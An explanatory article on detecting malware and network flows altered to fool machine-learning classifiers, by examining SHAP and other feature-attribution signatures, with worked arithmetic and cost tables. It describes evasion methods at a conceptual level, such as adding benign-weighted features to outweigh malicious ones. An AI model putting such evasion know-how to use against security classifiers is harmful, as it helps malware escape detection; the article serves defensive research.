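# Detecting adversarial malware and network traffic by their feature attributions

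## What is an attribution signature, and what is it meant to catch?

An attribution signature records how much each measured property of a file, or of a stretch of network traffic, pushed a machine-learning classifier towards the verdict "malicious" or "benign". Security researchers compute these signatures to catch malicious programs and traffic that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels them harmless, even though they still do damage. The alteration has to change properties that the classifier measures, and this may produce an unusual pattern in the signature. A second detector that examines the signature could then flag an attack that the classifier missed.

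The problem is the security version of the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately modified to make a model err. The best-documented cases are images, which are easier to modify than programs. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that a little white noise leaves a picture recognisable, whereas arbitrary changes to a program can stop it from working.

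### From a file or flow to a verdict

The base classifier is the one the attacker wants to fool. Software first measures a program or connection and records the measurements as a list of numbers, the feature vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this step as a function φ, which takes an object z from the problem space (real apps, files or connections) to a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. A function f, learned from labelled examples, then turns the vector into a score, and the verdict is malicious if the score reaches a threshold τ, that is, if f(φ(z)) ≥ τ. Because the classifier uses only the vector, two programs with the same vector get the same verdict, whatever they do when run.

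What φ measures therefore matters a great deal. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector for Android apps whose features are each 1 if the app contains a particular string of text and 0 if it doesn't. Four sets of strings come from the manifest, the file in which every app declares what it needs: hardware, permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system events it listens for. Four more come from the code: calls that require a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that malware often makes, and network addresses. The 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps in the study contained roughly 545,000 different strings in total, and each app's vector is almost entirely zeros.

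The feature set grows with the collection of apps. For *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detector and counted 389,957 features on apps from the original period and 1,486,191 on apps from 2017. Between 89% and 94% of the features were component names and network addresses, which an app's developer chooses. A malware author can rename a component without changing what the app does.

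Drebin learns a simple function that scores an app by adding up the weights of the strings present, with each string's weight set in training. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the features with the largest weights are a call named sendSMS (1.12) and the permission to send messages (0.84). Three more features related to messaging and the phone have weights of 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50. Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps.

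Windows programs share a file format, the Portable Executable, and their standard feature vector has a fixed length. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released features for 1.1 million files, with code that turns any such program into 2,351 numbers. Some of these numbers are computed without parsing the file. They cover how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, how random the bytes are in successive windows of the file (its entropy), and statistics on readable strings, such as how many look like web addresses. The rest come from parsing the file and cover its general properties, its header fields, the size and entropy of its sections, and the functions it imports from other libraries or exports to them. Because imported functions can have any name, a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 bins. Unrelated imports can land in the same bin, so a contribution credited to a bin can't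 always be traced to one import.

Anderson and Roth's baseline classifier adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. It detected 92.99% of the malware while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the benign files, and 98.2% while wrongly flagging 1% of them. Anderson and Roth describe the data as relatively easy because they counted a file as malicious only when more than 40 antivirus vendors had reported it.

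*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the collection with 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. It represents each file as a vector of 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381 in the second version of the features. Its baseline detected 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign files. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had missed at first. They call these files evasive because they got past the scanners, but nobody has established that the files' makers altered them to fool a machine-learning classifier.

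Intrusion detectors work on much shorter vectors. Each vector summarizes a flow, which Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, define as a sequence of packets that travel between two endpoints and share attributes such as addresses, ports and transport protocol. The summary gives the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the duration, the sizes of the largest and smallest packets, and the TCP flags, which mark events such as the opening and closing of a connection. It does not include the packets' contents. Sarhan and colleagues proposed a standard set of 43 features because four popular data sets had 49, 42, 44 and 75 features, with only three in common. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, added ten timing features,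 most of them statistics on the gaps between packets.

### Evasive inputs

An evasive input is a malicious sample that someone has altered so that the base classifier labels it benign. The definition in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) also requires that the altered file still do what the original did, which makes evasion difficult.

In Drebin, FakeInstaller's five largest feature weights add up to 3.55. Removing those features risks breaking the part of the app that earns money, but the attacker can instead add strings with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, explain that adding features is safer because an unused permission in the manifest, or code that never runs, changes the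 feature vector without changing the app's behaviour.

In many experiments, researchers use a feature-space attack, which edits the feature vector directly rather than changing a real app, file or connection. They look for a change δ such that f(x + δ) falls below the threshold. One common method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether a small increase in each feature would raise or lower the model's error, then moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that raises it. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, used this method against an intrusion detector for networks of connected devices, on flows with 39 features, including a minimum, an average and a maximum. The attack as they define it limits how far the values may move but does not keep the average between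 the minimum and the maximum, so an altered vector may describe a flow that could not exist.

This is a general weakness of such attacks on traffic. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that time, bytes and packet counts depend on one another, and that a careless change to a flag or port number can break the protocol. Some researchers therefore repair the numbers afterwards. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) changes only 42 features that an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. It leaves the server's responses unchanged, rounds whole-number features, and puts every minimum, mean and maximum back in order. These repairs remove the most obvious impossible values, but the attack still produces a row of feature values rather than actual traffic.

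A problem-space attack starts from the other end, with the real object. For software there is usually no way to run φ backwards from a desired vector to a working program, so the attacker changes the program, measures the effect, and searches for a combination that succeeds. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints for such an attack:

- The attacker needs changes that a machine can make automatically.
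- The program's behaviour has to survive them.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- Routine clean-up, such as the removal of dead code, must not undo the attack.

Real changes also have side effects. Code that an attacker inserts to add one feature often adds others.

Košťál and Jureček carried out such attacks on Windows files using five automatic generators, which made changes such as appending harmless content, adding unused sections or imports, renaming sections and removing signatures. Of the 44,347 altered files that they labelled by malware family, 98.35% evaded a classifier trained on EMBER features. But the same classifier had recognised only 42.1% of the unaltered source files, so the evasion rate overstates the attack's effect to the extent that it includes files the classifier would have missed anyway.

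An attacker on a live network has fewer options because he can change only outgoing packets, and only as he sends them. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that still achieved an evasion rate of at least 64.2% against most of the classifiers they tried. According to the paper, however, success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real objects. Results for a defence that has faced only feature-space attacks are also open to doubt, because it may have learned to recognise vectors that no attacker could send.

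### Attributions and the second stage

An attribution is a number that measures how far one feature of one sample pushed the base classifier's output up or down. For Drebin, as Melis and colleagues note, the attribution of a feature that is present is its weight, so no extra computation is needed. In the FakeInstaller example, sendSMS has an attribution of 1.12, and each string that the attacker adds as camouflage has a negative attribution. For neural networks and collections of decision trees, researchers estimate the attributions, for instance by replacing one feature with a reference value and recording how the output changes, or with SHAP, a family of methods that divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Together, the attributions of one sample form its attribution signature. For a flow with 39 features, the signature can be a list of 39 numbers or a few statistics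 computed from them.

The defence then runs in two stages. The base classifier classifies the input as usual. Software computes the attribution signature for that classification and passes it to a second-stage detector, which may be another trained model or just a threshold on some statistic. The detector flags the input if the signature is too far from normal. Sharma and colleagues trained their detector only on clean inputs, meaning benign or malicious samples that nobody has altered to fool the base classifier. Their detector therefore needs no training examples of evasion. The base classifier also needs no retraining.

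An alarm from the second stage marks the verdict as unreliable. It does not show that the sample is malware, which an analyst or a slower test still has to determine.

### Counting hits and false alarms

In one test, Sharma and colleagues gave the second stage 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 flows altered with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will flip a classifier's decision. The table below shows the results.

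| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered flows | 9,904 | 96 | 10,000 |
| Clean flows | 45 | 9,955 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of evasive inputs that the detector flags. Here the altered flows stand in for evasive inputs, and the detector flagged 9,904 out of 10,000, or 99.04%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that it flags, which was 45 out of 10,000, or 0.45%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which was 9,904 out of 9,949, or 99.5%.

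Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common evasive inputs are. They made up half of the flows in the test, far more than on any real network. With a million clean flows and a thousand evasive ones, a detector with the same two rates would raise about 4,500 false alarms and 990 correct ones, so its precision would be 18%.

All three figures also change with the threshold. A fourth measure, the AUC, covers every threshold at once. It is the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen evasive input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC in the DeepFool test was 0.9986. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but much of the curve lies at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept in practice. Joyce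 and colleagues observe that many malware-detection tasks require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and two detectors with almost the same AUC can have very different detection rates in that range.

Low false-alarm rates are hard to reach partly because harmless software is so varied. Arp and colleagues examined the benign apps that Drebin had wrongly flagged and found that most sent or received text messages and had access to sensitive data, and many showed little of the behaviour typical of benign apps. Such benign outliers may have attributions as unusual as those of disguised malware. The case for attribution signatures therefore depends on whether they can reveal evasion without flagging too many benign outliers, and whether they do so better than a simpler check on the features themselves.

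## Why would an evasive input have unusual attributions?

An evasive input does not necessarily have unusual attributions. The base classifier and the feature vector determine the attribution signature, so a malicious app with exactly the same vector as a benign app would also have the same signature. Most attackers stop well short of an exact match because they have to keep the malware working and need to change only enough to flip the classifier's verdict.

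Image researchers have suggested that such a partial disguise might show up in the attributions because the classifier's output is unstable where most attacks stop, or because an attack changes fragile features and leaves sturdier ones alone. A third reason applies more directly to malware. An attacker who can't remove the features that indicate malware has to outweigh them, which leaves large contributions both for and against a malicious classification.

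### Unstable outputs near the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of feature vectors whose score equals the threshold. Many attacks stop just past it, since further changes take effort and aren't needed to flip the verdict. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *ML-LOO* that altered inputs therefore land in an unstable region, where the attributions spread out.

Yang and colleagues measured the spread of attributions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they replaced one pixel value at a time with a reference value and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then altered the pictures with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a very small change that flips the predicted class, and repeated the measurement. Most altered pictures had more widely spread attributions than a typical unaltered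 one. This held for the standard deviation and for two statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values. They did not test whether instability was the cause.

Part of the effect may come from measuring attributions in probabilities. Many two-class models turn a score into a probability p with the logistic function, whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and about 0.01 where p is 0.99. The same small change in score therefore moves the probability about 25 times as far at the boundary as at 99% confidence, and the attributions grow in proportion. This happens without an attacker, since a clean input with a probability near 0.5 gets the same inflated attributions. Drebin doesn't have this effect because each attribution is a fixed weight, regardless of the app's distance from the boundary.

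Closeness to the decision boundary doesn't explain unusual attributions when the attacker pushes an input well past the boundary. Yang and colleagues found that the spread of the attributions did not reliably reveal altered pictures that the network misclassified with high confidence. They therefore also computed attributions for neurons in the network's middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain. After training on attacks of mixed confidence, the extended detector had an AUC of 0.988 on high-confidence Carlini–Wagner pictures but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. A detector that relied only on closeness to the boundary should have done better on the low-confidence pictures, so this one evidently relies at least partly on something else.

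Malware authors can also move their malware away from the decision boundary. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a Drebin classifier with working Android apps, which they built by transplanting slices of code from benign apps into malicious ones. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the classifier labeled the app benign, while the other continued until the app's score was within the range typical of benign apps. Both versions evaded the classifier every time, excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed.

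Even the direction of the change is uncertain. In *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Saito and Wang (2019) computed SHAP values for ImageNet photographs. In the pair they print, the network labelled the original an African elephant with 99.00% confidence and the altered copy a ping-pong ball with 99.21%. The altered copy had visibly smaller SHAP values. The distributions of absolute SHAP values over 1,000 test images also differed clearly between clean and altered pictures. Saito and Wang's explanation, that a network can't provide enough "evidence" for the wrong label, is also a conjecture. Their network, attack and attribution method all differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so both findings can be right. But a detector that flags only unusually large or widely spread attributions could miss attacks like the one Saito and Wang studied.

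### Fragile features change and robust ones stay

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built on Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. Both kinds help to predict the class. Robust features, such as the wheels in a picture of a car, survive small changes to the input, while non-robust features can be altered drastically by a small change and are often patterns that people can't see. Fidel and colleagues hypothesised that an attack changes the non-robust features and leaves most of the robust ones, so the attribution signature of an altered picture mixes two classes.

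Fidel and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car that they altered until the network labelled it a cat. They computed SHAP values for the 64 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer for each of the ten classes, giving a signature of 640 numbers. Plotted as grids, the signatures of normal cars share five distinctive rows, and those of cats share a patch of high values. The altered car's signature kept two of the five rows and gained part of the patch. The researchers interpret the two remaining rows as robust car features and the partial patch as non-robust cat features, but they call this "merely a speculation".

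The signatures of altered and clean pictures differed enough for their detector to separate the two with an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10, and 0.965 on attacks left out of its training. These figures do not identify which neurons respond to robust features or show that those neurons kept their contributions. In a two-dimensional map of the signatures, the clean pictures formed ten clusters, one for each class, and the altered pictures formed an eleventh. If every altered picture were a blend of its old class and its new one, one might expect a separate group for each pair of classes, but maps of this kind distort distances too much to rule a blend out.

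In malware, how fragile a feature is depends more on how hard it is for the attacker to change than on the size of the change. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) gives some idea of which Android features are easy to change. Researchers ran malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from reverse engineering. This deleted many of the features that the Drebin detector takes from the code but left the manifest mostly intact. Drebin still detected at least 90% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The result fits the idea that some features change while others stay the same, but DexGuard's changes weren't aimed at the classifier, and the researchers did not check whether the attributions showed this mixture.

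The same work includes a simulated mimicry attack that leaves much less of the original class behind. The researchers added features that are more common in benign apps and removed those that are more common in malware, except those in the manifest. After many changes, the malware had nearly the same share of features in each of Drebin's eight sets as benign apps did. The researchers conclude that no learning technique can then separate the two satisfactorily. The published comparison covers whole sets, so individual features might still differ, and the attack was carried out only in feature space. But as the malware's feature vectors become more like those of benign apps, so do its signatures, which leaves less of a mixture of the two classes to detect.

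### Outweighing evidence that the attacker can't remove

Suppose a linear classifier starts from a bias of −1.5, adds the weights of the features that an app contains, and labels the app malicious if the total is zero or more. A malicious app has features with weights of +2.0, +1.5 and +0.2, so its score is 2.2. The attacker can add features but can't remove any. Adding three features that weigh −0.9 each lowers the score to −0.5, so the classifier labels the app benign. An ordinary benign app might have only the +0.2 feature and one −0.9 feature. Each feature's attribution is its weight, so the signatures are easy to compare. The total in the table below is the sum of the attributions' absolute values, and both statistics leave out the bias.

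| App | Score | Total absolute attribution | Standard deviation over present features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Malware with three −0.9 features added | −0.5 | 6.4 | 1.19 |
| Malware with six −0.9 features added | −3.2 | 9.1 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary benign app | −2.2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

An attacker who only adds features can't avoid a large total absolute attribution, whichever features they choose. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the combined size of the negative ones. The score is −1.5 + P − N, which falls below zero only if N is greater than P − 1.5. The total absolute attribution, P + N, must then be greater than 2P − 1.5. For this malware P is at least 3.7, so any successful attack of this kind must end with a total above 5.9.

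Going further past the boundary doesn't make the attributions less unusual. With six additions, the score is lower than the ordinary benign app's, but the total rises to 9.1. High confidence undermines the boundary explanation but makes this pattern stronger. The standard deviation does fall slightly, because the added attributions are all alike.

However, this contrast depends on what the benign app contains. A harmless messaging app with the same two strong features and enough benign ones to outweigh them would have the same signature as the disguised malware.

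The score is harder to predict with real code because the side-effect features can raise or lower it. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore discarded slices of code that made an app look more malicious overall. In a linear model, the attacker must also offset any unwanted positive weight that remains, which increases the total further.

Amich and Eshete tested part of this explanation on Windows programs in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021). They made only additive changes to the features of malicious samples until the classifier labelled the samples benign. They then used LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a linear formula, to find whether each changed feature pushed the verdict towards "malicious" or "benign". On EMBER features, an average of 7.47% of the changed features still pushed towards "malicious" in a tree-based classifier,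 and 4.89% in a neural network. Few of the changes worked against the attacker, which is consistent with the explanation.

The results were much less clear for 1,549 features that record a program's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files. The share ranged from 32.96% to 60.73% across five classifiers. The simulated attacker knew the features but not the model, and an attacker who knew the model's weights would presumably waste fewer additions. LIME also only approximates the model, and Amich and Eshete suggest that its errors may explain some odd results, such as samples that failed to evade detection even though most of their changes seemed to help. Their measure counts the direction of each attribution but ignores its size, so it doesn't show whether the original malicious evidence kept its full weight, which the explanation also requires.

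An evasive input doesn't have to have unusual attributions if the model isn't linear. In a decision tree, an added feature can send a program down a branch that never tests the malicious feature. The malicious feature's contribution can then fall to zero even though the program still contains it.

An attacker who can remove or replace features doesn't need to outweigh them. Replacing both strong features in the example with a single −0.9 feature would give the malware exactly the same attributions as the ordinary benign app. Doing this to a real app is difficult. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* explains that removing a permission limits what the app can do. The attacker can encrypt a network address, or the code that makes a suspicious call, but the decryption routine may look suspicious too, and a mistake can break the app.

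Whether an attacker benefits from removing features also depends on the model. In the same paper, a simulated attacker knew the classifier and could both add features and remove those found in the code. The five features it changed most often were all added when it attacked the standard Drebin classifier, but all removed when it attacked a hardened version, whose training limits the size of every weight. Hardening the base classifier in this way may therefore weaken the pattern that the second-stage detector relies on.

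The standard classifier has a different drawback. It relies heavily on a few features, and its largest weight averaged 2.5, against 0.5 in the hardened version. Changing two features cut its detection rate to 60%, while the hardened version's rate fell that far only after fifteen changes. With such large weights, disguising malware may take only one or two added features, and clean apps can also have large attributions.

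Melis and colleagues examined an unaltered sample of FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends premium-rate text messages. A non-linear classifier had correctly labelled the sample malicious. Of its ten largest attributions, six pushed towards "malicious", with a combined relative attribution of 37.0%, and four pushed towards "benign", with 25.4%. The app therefore had large attributions of both signs before any attempt to disguise it.

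In the worked example, suppose the benign feature weighs −2.5 instead of −0.9. Adding this one feature now lowers the malware's score from 2.2 to −0.3, and its total absolute attribution is 6.2. The ordinary benign app, with the +0.2 feature and the −2.5 one, has a total of 2.7. The disguised malware's total is now little more than twice the benign app's, down from almost six times. The standard deviations are 1.74 and 1.35, which leaves less room for a threshold between them.

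## How are the attributions computed for each file or flow?

In neural networks and collections of decision trees, a feature's effect depends on what else the sample contains, so these models, unlike Drebin, have no fixed weights that could serve as attributions. Several formulas can compute attributions for them, but different formulas can produce different signatures for the same file.

### Four formulas

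Let f(x) be the base classifier's output for a sample x with d features, where higher values mean more malicious. The reference vector r holds the value that represents "missing" for each feature, and aᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

Leave-one-out (LOO) replaces one feature with its reference value and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

The software scores the original sample once and then scores one altered copy for each feature. If the reference value is zero, it can skip every feature that is already zero, so an Android app with 60 of Drebin's roughly 545,000 features would need 61 evaluations.

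Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through a neural network computes the slope of the output with respect to every feature. But a slope measures only the effect of a very small change, so where the output has levelled off, it can be close to zero even for a feature that determined the classification. The method does not work for decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

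Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the reference vector to the sample:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues used 64 points for most of their models in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), apart from the error in the sum. On Android features, the line from r to x passes through fractional values, such as 0.5 for a permission that an app either has or lacks.

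The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Imagine that the features join in a random order. Each feature's attribution is the average change in output at the moment it joins. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known, then

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S have joined before i. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the full output and the output with no features known.

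A model with two features is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the features are whether an app has permission to send text messages and whether it has a call that sends them. The model scores an app 0 if it has neither or only the call, 1 if it has only the permission, and 3 if it has both. The app in this example has both.

For LOO, removing the permission lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing the call lowers it from 3 to 1. The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the permission is added first, it raises the score by 1 and the call then raises it by 2. If the call is added first, it leaves the score at 0 and the permission then raises it by 3.

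The gradient methods need a formula that also covers values between 0 and 1, such as f = A + 2AB, where A is the permission and B is the call. At the app, where A and B are both 1, the slope is 3 for A and 2 for B. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes average 2 for A and 1 for B.

| Method | Permission | Call | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
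| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |

LOO counts the interaction between the features, which adds 2 to the score, once for each feature, so its attributions add up to more than the score. The methods agree in pairs only because the formula is so simple. In a real network, all four usually give different attributions.

LOO can also understate contributions. Suppose the model scores an app 3 if it has either feature or both, and 0 if it has neither. Removing just one feature from an app that has both doesn't change the score, so LOO gives each feature 0, while their Shapley values are 1.5 each. Malware that contains the same evidence twice could therefore have LOO attributions that are nearly all 0, which would hide the large opposing contributions that a second-stage detector might look for.

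### Approximating the Shapley value

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features. With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets, or about 550 billion for a flow with 39 features. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, measured a prediction time of roughly 8 microseconds per flow for a small neural network. At that speed, explaining one flow would take about 51 days. The methods in the SHAP family avoid evaluating every subset.

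KernelSHAP works on any model:

1. Choose a random subset of the features, called a coalition.
2. Keep the sample's own values for those features and take the rest from a background sample.
3. Score the mixed vector, and average the scores over the background set.
4. After many coalitions, fit a linear formula that predicts the average score from which features were kept. Its coefficients are the attributions.

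The fit gives a coalition of s of the d features the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, a fit to all the coalitions would return the exact Shapley values, so the error comes from using only some of them. The number of model evaluations is the number of coalitions times the number of background samples. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) describes an intrusion detector explained with a background set of 100 training samples. With 2,000 coalitions, a set of that size would require 200,000 evaluations for each flow.

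TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees without sampling coalitions. Any path through a tree tests only a few features, so the algorithm can go through each tree once, tracking what share of the coalitions would follow each branch. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. It suits the EMBER baseline, which has 100 trees. If each had 31 leaves and a depth of 10, TreeSHAP would take on the order of 310,000 small steps, whereas the 2,351 features have more than 10⁷⁰⁰ subsets.

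TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different attributions for the same file. One fills in missing features with values from a background set. The other follows both branches wherever a tree tests a missing feature and weights them by how many training samples went each way, so it needs no background set.

For neural networks, DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer are faster than KernelSHAP. DeepExplainer builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the sample and on a reference, then passes the difference in output back through the layers to the inputs. DeepExplainer averages the result over a background set. GradientExplainer is a randomised form of integrated gradients. It repeatedly picks a background sample and a random point on the line between that sample and the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the background sample, and averages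 the results. *SoK* (2022) calls this method GradientSHAP.

Traffic researchers usually choose an attribution method based on the model they are explaining. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann used KernelSHAP for their neural network and TreeSHAP for their random forest. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used DeepExplainer in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*.

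KernelSHAP's random sampling is a problem for a detector that compares signatures. Warnecke and colleagues ran KernelSHAP several times on the same Android apps, using a neural network trained on Drebin's features, and compared the ten features with the largest attributions. On average, only 26% of them were the same from run to run. Gradients and integrated gradients returned the same ten every time. Fixing the random seed would make KernelSHAP repeatable but would not remove the sampling error.

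It also returned all zeros for some benign apps. Warnecke and colleagues' version removed features at random and relied on some of the altered copies changing class. Removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious, and only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. A defence against evasion works on the inputs that the base classifier labels benign, so it could get empty signatures for many of them. Disguised malware might behave differently, since removing the disguise would expose the malicious features again, but Warnecke and colleagues did not test that.

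### Cost per sample

The table below counts model evaluations for one flow with 39 features. A gradient method also needs a backward pass for each evaluation.

| Method | Evaluations | For 39 features |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | One per feature, plus one | 40 |
| Gradient times input | One | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 64 points | One per point | 64 |
| DeepExplainer, 100 background samples | About one per background sample | About 100 |
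| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions, 100 background samples | Coalitions × background samples | 200,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, one reference vector | 2ᵈ | 550 billion |

This count doesn't apply to TreeSHAP, which has its own method of going through the trees, so only measured times are informative. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP on a ten-core processor running a desktop operating system, using flows with 39 features. The next table lists those times alongside Warnecke and colleagues' measurements on a server processor.

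| Base classifier | Method | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Android apps (Warnecke and colleagues) | Gradients | 8.1 ms |
| | Integrated gradients | 110 ms |
| | KernelSHAP | 9.1 s |
| Neural network, PDF files (Warnecke and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | 0.054 ms |
| | KernelSHAP | 430 ms |
| Boosted trees, flows (Tolay) | TreeSHAP | 0.29 ms |
| Random forest, flows (Tolay) | TreeSHAP | 140 ms |

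The KernelSHAP times are too low because they leave out the work of creating and classifying the altered copies. The large gap between Tolay's two tree models is probably due to their depth and size. The random forest had trees up to 20 levels deep, against 8 for the boosted trees, and took up 25 times as much storage.

A mail gateway could run most of these methods. If it received ten attachments a second, then at the Android timings integrated gradients would need two processors and KernelSHAP about 91, and few people would notice if an email arrived some seconds late.

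Busy network links leave much less time for each explanation. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets a limit of 100 microseconds per flow, or 10,000 flows a second on one processor core, and its classifiers took between 8.6 and 37.3 microseconds. TreeSHAP on Tolay's boosted trees would take almost three times the limit. Explaining 10,000 flows a second would take three computers like Tolay's with the boosted trees and about 1,400 with the random forest. In *XAI-SDN* (2026), which uses a random forest to detect denial-of-service attacks, TreeSHAP took 0.5 milliseconds per explained flow and cut throughput from 60,606 flows a second to 1,953.

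Computing attributions for only some flows reduces the work, but the usual selection leaves out every evasive flow because, as in *XAI-SDN*, it includes only flows labeled as attacks. Tolay tested several selection rules on equal numbers of benign and attack flows. Explaining only the predicted attacks halved the computation but covered none of the missed attacks. Explaining only the uncertain predictions, with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, cut the computation by more than 99.5% but covered few of the missed attacks.

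A third rule added every flow classified as benign whose attack probability was above a very low threshold, 0.0065 for the boosted trees. This covered 95% of the missed attacks. A defence against evasion could drop the predicted attacks from that rule and compute signatures for only about 28% of the flows. However, the test used undisguised attacks, and an attacker who pushed the probability below the threshold would escape the second stage.

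### Choices that change the signature

The choice of reference value can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear model adds 0.4 to the score for each second that a flow lasts. For a three-second flow, the duration has an attribution of +1.2 if the reference is zero, but −0.8 if the reference is a background set of benign flows that last five seconds on average.

A background set also gives attributions to features that a sample lacks, so an Android signature is no longer mostly zeros. If 90% of the background apps contain a string with a weight of 1, the string's Shapley value is +0.1 in an app that has it and −0.9 in an app that doesn't. A second-stage detector can learn from sparse or dense signatures, but it has to use the same background set throughout. Drawing a new random set for each batch would shift the signatures even without an attack.

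Attributions also depend on which of the classifier's outputs they explain. Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds and convert it into a probability, which inflates attributions near the decision boundary. Attributions in log-odds avoid this inflation, but the detector also loses any benefit from it. Tolay found that TreeSHAP's attributions for the boosted trees added up correctly in log-odds, its default, and that checking them against the probability was not valid.

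Attribution software may also explain the predicted class rather than the malicious class. For a two-class model, the signs of the attributions then flip when an attack changes the verdict, and a detector that combines both verdicts has to account for this.

A detector for a neural network can compute attributions for the neurons in an internal layer instead of the input features, as Fidel and colleagues' image detector does. This can make the signature much shorter when there are many input features. However, an analyst can't interpret such a signature, and retraining the network can change what each neuron responds to. The method also doesn't work for decision trees, which have no internal layers.

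EMBER hashes imports into bins, so LOO can remove only a whole bin rather than an individual import. EMBER uses the same hash function for every file, which keeps the signatures comparable. But an attacker could change the value of a suspicious import's bin by adding a harmless import that hashes to the same bin.

Signatures vary even when all these choices stay fixed. Tolay made small changes to 100 flows, altering nine continuous features by about 1% of their normal spread, and kept only changes that left the verdict the same and the attack probability within 0.05 of its original value. The overlap between the five largest attributions before and after (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set) averaged 0.89 for the random forest and 0.78 for the boosted trees. The boosted trees took far less computation to explain, but their attributions were less stable. A second-stage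 detector has to allow for this much variation before it can treat a change as evidence of an attack.

### SHAP and related malware features

The features of a Windows program are closely related. For example, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, changes its byte counts, entropy and readable strings. SHAP therefore needs a rule for handling related features when one of them is "missing".

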